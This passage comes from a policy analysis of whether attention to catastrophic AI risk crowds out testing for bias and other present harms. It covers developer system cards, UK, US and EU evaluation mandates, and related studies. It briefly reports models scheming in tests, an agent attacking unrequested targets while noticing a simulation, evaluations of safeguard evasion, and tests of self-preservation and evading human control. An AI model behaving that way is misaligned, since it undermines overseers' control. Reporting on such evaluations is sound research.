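- They answered by themselves, so the study couldn't pick up people copying each other's focus.
- They could rate every risk highly, because a high score for one didn't use up anything needed for another.

Hoes described the result more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

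There is a little evidence on longer exposure. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70 percent chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. The survey covered that probability, people's confidence in it and how high a priority the risk should be, so it can't show whether anyone left caring less about present harms such as biased algorithms.

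### Searches, followers and policy in 2023

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, looked at the events of 2023 for signs that this worry had distracted from present harms. He pointed out that people on both sides had made confident claims about this that they could have checked.

Grunewald looked first at policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain, however, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. Grunewald counted this as some evidence that extinction risk was taking attention from present harms, but he gave it less weight than the order because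 an international summit is a natural place to discuss risks that would affect every country.

He then used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, including particular harms, people who campaign on them, and organisations. His model allowed for general interest in AI, which would raise searches for almost everything related to it.

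Two of the 14 estimates were clearly positive, two were clearly negative, and the other ten had 95 percent intervals that included zero. When search interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much searches usually vary), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.1 to 0.5. Interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Grunewald considered these effects fairly weak, since 0.3 standard deviations is about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 62nd.

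Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations after existential risk became prominent, so comparing the two periods shows no distraction. Grunewald's model suggests that they would have risen further if people had been less interested in extinction. But copyright covers far more than AI, and he thought he could learn little from the topic.

He also warned that something outside the model, such as a congressional hearing on both extinction and biased algorithms, could be driving both kinds of search.

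His own check is another reason for caution. The model estimated that interest in existential risk had an effect of only 0.1 on searches for Eliezer Yudkowsky, even though Yudkowsky's article in Time magazine helped make the subject famous. If the method barely detects that connection, it could easily miss a real effect on searches for Buolamwini.

On Twitter, people who campaign on present harms seemed to gain followers faster during and after the surge of interest in extinction risk from AI. The sudden increases were clearest for Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan. All three were known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, so some of their new followers may have come for the argument about extinction and had little interest in bias or labour. Grants to groups working on present harms had also not collapsed.

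Grunewald thought each piece of evidence was weak alone but that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction claim. He also came to think that distraction was the wrong thing to argue about, because calling something a distraction assumes that it matters less. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within a few decades at 10 percent would welcome a shift of attention towards it, while someone who puts it near zero would object to giving it even a little. Better data on searches wouldn't narrow their disagreement.

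### Opinion and coalition politics

When Hoes and Gilardi published their experiment in April 2025, Narayanan said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiment hadn't persuaded him. He distinguished the worry about individual opinions, which the experiment tested, from the worry about the coalitions of campaigners that influence policy.

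Narayanan doesn't think the worry about coalitions has come true either. He said that since the 2023 executive order, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other, despite being generally unwilling to work together. This is possible because a politician can gather support for one measure from people who want it for different reasons. For instance, someone worried about bioweapons and someone worried about discrimination could both support a rule that developers must disclose their tests, without coordinating.

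Narayanan's view has some weight because he gave up an argument he had made. But it is a judgment about politics, and nobody has measured how much each coalition gained. Both groups can also back a law that gives one of them most of what it wanted.

Ethics and safety researchers seem to ignore each other more than they fight, at least in their research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified only 32 of the papers they studied as "radical confrontation", meaning that they directly tried to discredit the other side. Ethics papers fell into this category more often than safety papers.

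Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than Narayanan. He argues that people should usually assume a claim of distraction is false, because explaining one danger of something rarely makes its other dangers seem smaller. He expects most measures against existential risk to help with present harms or leave them unaffected. He accepts two exceptions: a political debate sometimes has room for only a few arguments, and anyone dividing a limited budget has to choose.

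He also read the experiment as showing that headlines about extinction clearly increase concern about present harms. That reading is too strong, because the increase in perceived capability was clear only in the first study.

Mowshowitz thinks AI "ethics" has done more damage to the campaign against existential risk than the campaign has done to it. He says the association between them made the word "safety" toxic to the Trump administration and to many people in Congress, some of whom will listen once someone explains the actual concern. He gives no data for this.

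With the general public, talking about present harms may well help. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, so they have a professional interest in what persuades people. Mowshowitz could still be right about Washington, where an association with present harms might put off an official who dislikes "ethics".

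Hoes and Gilardi's experiment tested only whether concern about extinction reduces concern about present harms, so the opposite effect might still exist. Their data could help show whether it does, because one group read only about immediate risks.

Some people who worry about extinction think it would do more damage if concern about present harms took attention from catastrophic risk. They fear that someone who sees bias as the main problem will put money and talent into fixing it and then support building ever more powerful systems. They also argue that halting development would give people time to deal with present harms, while fixing bias would not stop a powerful system from escaping control. This argument holds only if halting development is both desirable and possible.

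Richards and colleagues claim the opposite, that prioritizing existential risk may hinder work on known harms but "the converse is not true". Each side therefore believes that the other's priorities distract from its own. Nobody has tested the two claims against each other where money or laws were at stake.

Another reply is that the experiment's result may hold only for people who know little about the subject. People deeply committed to one cause can be very dismissive of the other, and they are more likely to run a foundation's AI programme or decide what a laboratory tests.

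### From concern to a testing budget

How much people worry about present harms is a poor guide to how much testing those harms will get. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against individuals being distracted from present harms, but doesn't show how institutions set agendas or direct funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

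When a budget is fixed, concern about catastrophe can crowd out funding for present harms even if nobody becomes less concerned about those harms. Suppose a funder rates its concern about bias at 8 out of 10 and its concern about catastrophe at 5, and divides a budget of 100 in proportion. Tests for bias get 8/13 of the budget, or 61.5. If the funder then reads some alarming headlines and raises its catastrophe rating to 5.3, an increase about as large as the one in the third study's ten-point capability rating, tests for bias get 60.2. If a year of alarming news raises the catastrophe rating to 7, they get 53.3, even though the funder still rates bias at 8.

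| Rating of bias | Rating of catastrophe | Amount for bias tests from a budget of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 61.5 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 7 | 53.3 |

In the last case, the budget would have to grow to about 115 for bias tests to get their original 61.5. A funder alarmed about AI in general might well increase it by that much, so both kinds of test could gain. Surveys of how worried people are don't show whether such an increase is likely, because respondents don't have a budget to divide.

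The finding that attention is limited is more relevant to a laboratory than the finding that worry is not. A team with three weeks before a release can be sincerely concerned about privacy and still spend all three weeks testing for cyberattack risks. Legislators with crowded calendars can also neglect a problem they care about.

A better experiment would recruit foundation staff, legislative aides and people who plan tests at AI companies. Some would read about catastrophic risk, some about present harms and some about an unrelated subject. Each would then divide a fixed budget among tests for cyberattacks, unsanctioned behaviour, weak safeguards, bias and privacy leaks, and say how large the budget should be. How they divided the budget would show whether the kinds of evaluation compete for a share, and the size they chose would show whether alarm brings in enough new money to make up for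 a smaller share. The experiment would measure only what people say they would do, so a laboratory's published test results would still be better evidence of how it divides its effort.

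## Which evaluations do developers report, and which do they drop?

Developers choose which of their test results to publish, and publicity gives them a reason to favour dramatic ones. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that journalists and social media users reward reports of new and frightening model capabilities, which puts pressure on outside evaluators to look for them. Developers also benefit, because a company that claims to be close to human-level AI sounds more convincing when an evaluator finds that its model can plan and scheme. The company can encourage such findings through the access it gives evaluators and the results it features in its system card.

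Propensity results are harder to publicise. Leicht thinks the public might at best distinguish between a model that "could", "can" and "will" do something, and that a headline works almost as well at a rate of 1 percent as at 50. This gives evaluators less reason to pay for a precise estimate. If an agent misbehaves in one of 100 test runs, that's enough for a headline, but the true rate could be from about 0.03 to 5.4 percent. If it misbehaves in 20 of 2,000 runs, the range narrows to roughly 0.6 to 1.5 percent. At a hypothetical $20 a run, the more precise estimate costs $40,000 instead of $2,000.

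Leicht doesn't count headlines or tests, and he says only that demand for striking capability results "might" detract from propensity research. If he is right, we might expect system cards to cover capabilities in more detail than behaviour.

Leicht also describes a "rabbit-duck problem", named after the drawing that can be seen as either animal. When a model does something alarming in a test, worried readers take it as proof of danger, while unworried readers reply that somebody prompted it to misbehave. Leicht finds both readings too simple, because the alarming ability may just come with greater general ability, and people outside the laboratory will also prompt models to do bad things. He expects that if legislators tried to define a level of scheming at which a model must stay off the internet, safety advocates and critics of regulation would cite the same test for opposite conclusions.

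His remedy for risks from the model itself is to put propensity tests in the headlines, since critics can't so easily object that someone asked for the behaviour. They can still object to other things. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack, but it also often noted that it was in a simulation. For misuse, Leicht would like evaluators to explain how much harm a model's help would add. (He also worries that releasing models despite alarming results teaches people to ignore such results.)

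### What 186 developer reports contained

Leicht is writing about tests for severe risks. On social impact there are actual counts. Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, plus 248 sources that appeared later, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. Volunteers scored each report in the seven areas of social impact:

- 0 if it contained no evaluation
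- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias
- 2 for a concrete result with little about the method
- 3 for enough detail to make the test properly understandable

For environmental and financial costs, a developer could get a 1 for naming the hardware and running time, which someone else could use to estimate the costs. Two people independently scored 390 of the items and agreed exactly on 85 percent of them. The scores measure how fully a developer reported a test, so a bad test with a thorough write-up could still get a 3.

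Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part of the gap arises because the data set gave a developer a zero for any area it didn't report on, such as privacy, but included third parties only for the areas they had evaluated.

The 186 release-time reports were each scored in seven areas, and 873 of the 1,302 scores are zero, meaning the developer reported nothing in that area. The average score is about 0.56, which is lower than 0.77, apparently because the higher figure includes what developers published later. The 429 scores above zero average about 1.7 (0.56 × 1,302 / 429). When developers did report something, they gave less detail than outsiders, but the difference was about half as large as the headline figures suggest.

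| Area | Developers reporting anything at release | Third-party evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

Outside evaluators supply some of the evaluations of bias and unequal performance that developers don't report. But just over half of outside evaluations are about sensitive content, which developers already report on most often, and none are about labour.

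Average scores also varied a lot between developers. Google had the highest at 1.30, followed by Meta at 1.18. OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI scored zero in every area for all three of its models.

### Has reporting declined?

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has decreased over time, especially on bias and environmental impact. The yearly averages below come from their quarterly scores for release-time reports, weighted by the number of models in each quarter.

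| Year | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The fall in environmental reporting is large. Bias reporting fell too, but by less, and privacy reporting had hardly anywhere to fall from.

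The quarterly figures vary much more. The average score for bias rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, its highest level since early 2023. Only 11 models came out in the third quarter, so one report that scored 3 instead of 0 would have raised the average by 0.27, and three would account for the whole increase. A reader could therefore see a collapse in the second quarter's figure or a recovery in the third's.

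A change in who releases models could also lower the average. Chinese developers averaged 0.31 and American ones 0.72, so a larger share of releases from China would lower the average even if no company reported less than before. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because some companies' own reporting got worse. Meta reported thoroughly on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

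Some results that seem to have been dropped are published later. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model, and environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came out six to 18 months after release. By then, many customers would already have chosen a model.

### Why developers leave results out

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in the autumn of 2025. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation.

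A model designer at an American company said that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". An evaluation developer at a Canadian company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Both describe a choice to keep quiet, which more staff or money for testing wouldn't change.

Concern for reputation can also encourage companies to test. A university researcher said that companies worry about toxic output because it is already part of their corporate risk management, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputational risk. A chatbot that produces hate speech can publicly embarrass a company in a way that slightly worse answers for one group of people don't. This explanation fits the numbers for sensitive content.

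Some evaluations are missing because nobody knows how to do them well. Interviewees said that most areas of social impact had few meaningful evaluations and that new ones took a long time to design. Reuel and colleagues put privacy and labour in this category. They treat environmental impact differently because developers used to report it, but it can also be hard to measure. One interviewee pointed out that converting energy use into actual power consumption depends on where the data centre is, and that some computing providers won't disclose even its zip code.

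The same American model designer gave a commercial explanation, saying that social-impact tests often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Much of the evidence on politics and business comes from this one person, so these remarks may not represent the industry as a whole. They are still useful because companies seldom admit such things in system cards.

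### Is this crowding out?

Social-impact reporting fell in the same years that testing for catastrophic risks grew. Reuel and colleagues can't show whether one displaced the other, because they left tests for catastrophic risks out of their data.

None of the quoted interviewees blames catastrophic-risk testing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the interviewers asked about barriers such as time, legal risk and resources, but not about competition from other kinds of testing. One non-profit employee did mention a lack of research staff, which could result from either that competition or a small budget.

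For environmental costs, crowding out is an unlikely explanation. A company that has already recorded its electricity use gives up very little cyber testing by disclosing it. The timing is wrong too. The average for environmental reporting was 1.43 in the last quarter of 2022 and 0.75 in the first quarter of 2023, before most developers had any regular programme of dangerous-capability tests. (The 2023 figure covers only four models.)

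Displacement is more plausible for bias, where a good test needs skilled people who could be doing something else. To find out, someone could score the tests of cyber ability, biology, propensities and safeguards in the same 186 reports on the same scale, then compare developers that greatly expanded those tests with developers that never ran them. If bias scores fell by 0.4 in both groups, something else must have caused the fall. If they fell by 0.6 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, displacement would be a serious possibility, although the groups would also differ in other ways.

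### Anthropic's cards from 2023 to 2026

One company's documents can show how the balance between kinds of evaluation has shifted. Anthropic's *Claude 2*, its 2023 announcement of the model, gave precise scores for coding and school mathematics and mentioned an internal safety test that used a large set of harmful prompts. An announcement is partly an advertisement, so it's a poor baseline for comparing how many pages later documents give to each kind of evaluation.

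Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) focused on core capabilities, safety, societal impacts and catastrophic risk. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 listed seven areas of evaluation, and societal impact was no longer one of them. The card still included bias tests, in a chapter called "Safeguards and harmlessness".

The page numbers in the 2026 card's table of contents give a rough idea of the space for each kind of test.

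| Kind of evaluation | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 41 | 21% |
| General capability | 40 | 21% |
| Dangerous capability | 39 | 20% |
| Model welfare | 27 | 14% |
| Safeguards | 25 | 13% |
| Child safety, mental health, bias and elections | 13 | 7% |
| Risk process and overall judgments | 7 | 4% |

The count measures each section from its first page to the first page of the next, so any entry could be off by about a page. Some of the sorting is also debatable. Eight of the pages counted under dangerous capability cover skills that would help a model evade its safeguards, and Anthropic puts them in its alignment chapter. Counting them under propensity instead would make the split 49 pages to 31.

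Either way, propensity gets more space than dangerous capability, which is not what one would expect from Leicht's argument. He used OpenAI's o1 as his example, and developers have had several alarming incidents to explain since then. Anthropic may also be unusual among developers. And Leicht's argument is partly about what newspapers report, which a table of contents doesn't show.

Model welfare (how the model perceives its own circumstances and whether it shows signs of distress) gets about twice as much space as the tests of child safety, mental health, bias and elections combined. People who prioritize present harms could fairly object to that.

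But those 13 pages are an increase. The next table uses the same method for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 cards and the September card.

| Pages on | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Political even-handedness | 1 | 1 | 2 |
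| Social bias (the BBQ questions) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Election integrity | no section | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 13 |

Anthropic was not scaling back these tests in 2026, even though its models kept crossing dangerous thresholds. The whole system card has probably grown too. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that the card for that model, published in November 2025, ran to 150 pages. The September 2026 card runs to at least 210. A card has no page limit, so a long chapter on biology doesn't require cutting the chapter on bias.

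Readers' attention is limited, and most will stop at the executive summary. In the September card's summary, Anthropic gave separate findings for biology, cyber ability, alignment and model welfare. It included bias only in a list of things tested, without a separate result.

Page counts are also a bad measure of effort. A month of work by biologists might take up one paragraph, while an automated benchmark with six charts fills three pages. Page counts do show whether a company gave a subject its own section, but a missing section doesn't prove that nobody ran the test. Anthropic warned in 2024 that the Claude 3 card did not cover all of the company's research. Mowshowitz complained that Google's much shorter overview for Gemini 3 Pro mentioned tests without giving the results, and that Anthropic's card sometimes did the same. A card's contents can also change after publication, as when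 Anthropic added a section on a web-browsing benchmark to the Opus 4.5 card.

### Tests that other people asked for

None of the newer tests in the table depends on first finding that a model can hack or help build a weapon. Political even-handedness is the clearest case. In November 2025, Anthropic published an automated method for measuring political bias and results that compared Claude favourably with its competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that it did so as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic described the work as part of a continuing effort, so the campaign may not have been the reason for it, but the company had a strong incentive to show that it was neutral.

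The political climate that made one company downplay bias may therefore have encouraged another to publish a new kind of bias test. The new test didn't replace the old one at Anthropic, where the BBQ questions still got more pages than political even-handedness in all three cards. Other developers could replace the old test with the new one, and a "bias" score that combined political bias with racial and gender bias might then stay level even as tests for the latter disappeared.

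Election integrity had its own section by May 2026, six months before the American midterm elections. A single bad conversation about child safety or self-harm can badly damage a company, which fits what the university researcher said about reputational risk. In July, Anthropic mentioned user wellbeing, child safety and bias in the summary of its card for Claude Opus 5 and reported that the model performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

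Nobody with similar influence seems to be asking Anthropic about its electricity use. The September card's table of contents has no heading for environmental costs, financial costs or privacy, where Anthropic averaged 0.0, 0.22 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 3 in the earlier data from Reuel and colleagues. Anthropic does have a short passage about the crowd workers who help train and test its models. It says it uses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces, but gives no wages, hours or numbers of workers. That passage would probably earn a 1 on the same scale.

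## What happens when governments choose which risks to test for?

A government can influence what evaluators test by giving a public institute a list of tasks or by passing a law that makes developers assess particular risks. Evaluators then know that a minister or regulator will ask for results on those risks, while testing for other risks depends on whether they have spare time and are willing to do it.

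Work that isn't on the list is also the first to lose staff when something unexpected happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute has 20 testers and ministers have asked it to cover cyberattacks and biological weapons. Each subject takes eight people, which leaves four for everything else, including bias. Then a frightening new model comes out, and the cyber work needs 11 people. The institute can't take the extra three from biology, so they come from the remaining four. The other work loses 75 percent of its testers, although only 15 percent of the institute's staff have changed jobs.

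An institute can use spare time to work on a risk that ministers overlooked, but not one they have ruled out, as British ministers did with bias in 2025.

### Britain rules out bias

When the British government founded AISI in November 2023, it promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, according to PublicTechnology's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*. The science department that runs AISI set out four priorities for its early tests in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023):

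- capabilities that could help people carry out cyberattacks, build weapons or spread disinformation
- societal impacts, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- weaknesses in safeguards
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive people or copy itself

AISI soon designed its own bias test, which it described the following February (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, acting as a friend, recommend a career for each one. For a teenager who liked French and history, one model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 percent of the time if the parents were affluent and 13 percent of the time if they were less affluent. The figures for becoming a historian were 4 percent and 74 percent. AISI chose career advice because it could plausibly affect a person's future earnings.

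AISI had only about two dozen researchers then, and it said its future work on societal impacts would focus particularly on how AI affects people's psychology and beliefs. It may therefore have been moving away from work on bias a year before ministers ruled that work out.

A different UK government renamed AISI on 14 February 2025. Its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". AISI also got a new team to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

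Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, insisted that AISI's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth may have been right that most of the effort went to security. But AISI had included bias in its original plan and tested for it, so its work could stay the same only if it had already stopped testing for bias.

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, as saying it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop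 solutions to bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly.

Neither sounds like a replacement for a team that tests new models. We would say that bias testing had moved if another body had testers, access to the models and a duty to examine them. Kyle mentions no such body in his letter, so it is more accurate to say that the government dropped this kind of test at AISI and kept some other work on bias.

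AISI continued to work on societal impacts, however. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The table compares the original plan for societal impacts with AISI's later work.

| Subject | In the 2023 plan | After the change of name |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Ruled out as a focus |
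| Privacy | Yes | Not an area of its own |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological effects | Yes | Yes |
| Overreliance on AI and disruption to jobs | Not among the test priorities | Yes |
| Environmental effects | Not among the test priorities | Left out of AISI's trends report |

Some of this work is substantial. The AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed 2,028 people in the UK and found that 33 percent had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and that 4 percent did so daily. An AISI experiment on political information found that chatbots and ordinary internet searches had almost the same effect on what people knew. AISI was still recruiting for a Societal Impacts team in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Research Engineer*. The advertisement mentions crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and social engineering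 (tricking people into giving up information or access), but not bias.

AISI says in its trends report that it studies societal effects "closely coupled with capability progress" and leaves out more diffuse economic or environmental ones. Persuasion clearly fits this criterion, since AISI found that larger models were more persuasive. Electricity use fits less clearly, as does unfair career advice, which a weak model can also give. The criterion therefore favours the social-impact tests that are most like capability tests.

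Unequal treatment could still come up in AISI's other work. One study in its research agenda tests how well AI can deceive people in a game, and AISI hopes to learn whether some groups are easier to deceive than others. The result would be useful to someone worried about discrimination, although it would measure a difference between people, not whether the model treats them fairly.

Propensity and safeguard testing benefited from the mandate. AISI plans to test whether models try to preserve themselves or get around human control, and its safeguards team attacks the protections on new models before release. Kyle also told the committee chair that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. So people who worry about catastrophe and want more testing of behaviour and safeguards had little reason to object to AISI's programme.

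Changing political priorities explain the exclusion of bias better than a victory for people worried about catastrophe does. The announcement came days after an international AI summit in Paris, and Fortune (2025) noted how closely Kyle's message resembled the Trump administration's warnings against being too cautious about AI.

Some people who worry about catastrophe also disliked the change, so it probably wasn't a clear win for their side. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) called it a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus", because "security" suggests an attacker, while "safety" also covers failures that involve no attacker. The AI Now Institute, which is much closer to those who prioritize present harms, objected to AISI's partnership with a defence laboratory.

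But the UK government had put catastrophic risks first from the beginning. In its introduction to the 2023 AI Safety Summit, it chose misuse and loss of control as the main subjects and said other international work was the best way to deal with bias and discrimination. Ministers could build on that view when they ruled bias out in 2025.

### The United States drops "safety"

In 2024 the American institute's job was to deal with risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). Risks to individual rights would naturally include discrimination and violations of privacy.

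Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that the institute would become CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security. CAISI would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that no longer included individual rights. It would also look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, compare American AI with that of rival countries, and resist foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome.

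Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw the new name as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation and speed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission would continue. Both have a point, because testing whether models can help with cyberattacks could continue much as before, but the institute had lost the part of its mandate that justified a federal test for discrimination.

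The evidence that the institute dropped a commitment is stronger than the evidence that any bias testing was displaced. The 2024 strategy promised to protect individual rights, but it described what the institute meant to do and doesn't show that anyone there ever tested an advanced model for bias.

People worried about AI escaping human control didn't obviously gain either. Lutnick didn't mention that risk, and sceptics could easily say it isn't "demonstrable". The words "such as" leave CAISI some room to run propensity tests on American models, but it would have to justify them itself. The reform also took "safety" out of the institute's name, so it would be strange to blame it on people worried about catastrophe. A change of political priorities is more likely, given Lutnick's talk of censorship and foreign regulation.

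CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Its parent agency, NIST, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. That arrangement suits capability tests much better than tests of how well a finished product's safeguards work, though NIST doesn't break the total down by type of evaluation.

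The agreements are voluntary, and the government can change what it wants from them, so tests can be added or dropped without a new law. CAISI first signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

Being on the list guaranteed that the tests took place but gave them little influence. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described CAISI as having some of the best technical staff in Washington, but noted that nobody in government or the AI companies was legally obliged to follow its advice. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days before the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and its findings apparently had little effect on the decision. The White House had also removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four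 days after he started as CAISI's director.

In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Other evaluators can't use unpublished results to decide which models need more safeguard tests, and they can't reuse or criticise unpublished methods, so much of the benefit that capability tests could have for other safety evaluations depends on publication.

Transformer also noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their latest models described several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This may show that AISI, which has far more money and staff, did better work. But CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies fixed without publicly crediting it.

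CAISI's other work could still help with a wider range of tests. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. CAISI has also asked for comments on good practice in automated benchmark testing, which would be as relevant to bias tests as to hacking tests.

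A bill in Congress would write CAISI's present role into law. Transformer's reporting suggests that this would make the office harder to abolish and help it recruit. The bill would also make CAISI's current list of tasks more permanent, so anyone who wants individual rights back in the mandate has a reason to ask before it passes.

### Europe's four compulsory risks

The EU instead put the duty on developers. Its AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) if they pose a "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a large impact because of the models' reach or the harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right, so the definition can cover discrimination.

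A voluntary Code of Practice tells developers how they can comply. Its authors changed their minds about discrimination as they wrote it.

| Version | Date | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | On the main list of systemic risks, if large in scale |
| Third draft | March 2025 | On a second list of risks that developers might consider |
| Final Code | July 2025 | Developers must consider it when looking for systemic risks, but need not assess it in full unless they find one |

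Every developer that signs the Code's safety chapter has to assess four risks in full: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-offence; and harmful manipulation. The developer also lists other possible risks, including harm to fundamental rights, and decides which are systemic. Only those go on to full analysis and testing.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model recommends lower salaries to women. If the developer decides this is a systemic risk, it has to measure how serious the problem is and deal with it. If it decides the effect is too small, or that older models do the same thing, the Code requires nothing more, whereas a developer can't avoid a cyber test this way.

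Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament objected to the third draft of the Code because it made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights largely optional. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, left the drafting process because it thought the Code neglected the risk to reliable information. The final version met some of this criticism, since developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for risks, but they still make the first judgment about their own models.

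Developers mostly complained that the Code was too demanding. Meta refused to sign it, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code.

The best argument for the short list is the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A small, old chatbot can be as prejudiced as a new one, but it can't break into a hardened network. However, the same definition also refers to reach, which supports a longer list. A model that thousands of employers use to sort job applications could do more harm than one prejudiced manager, because the employers may all reject the same sort of person, who then has nowhere else to apply.

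The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, including checks for bias in the data. Those rules could catch the problem when an employer uses the model, but by then the developer has already trained and released it.

The EU had no existing requirement to test general-purpose models for discrimination, so the Code didn't displace one. The first draft would have created demand for such tests, but the final Code did not. Of the three governments, the EU came closest to a direct contest between kinds of risk, since the Code's drafters had to decide which ones every developer must assess. But the first draft included both catastrophic risks and discrimination, and companies that wanted fewer duties had a reason to prefer a shorter list whatever was on it. The changes between drafts can't show how much was due to competition between risks and how much to pressure for fewer duties.

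Which risks governments choose already affects funding. Manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks, which helps explain the Founders Pledge grants for manipulation tests. A donor who wanted to help the EU enforce its rules would have had less reason to fund discrimination tests.

### What state laws make developers test

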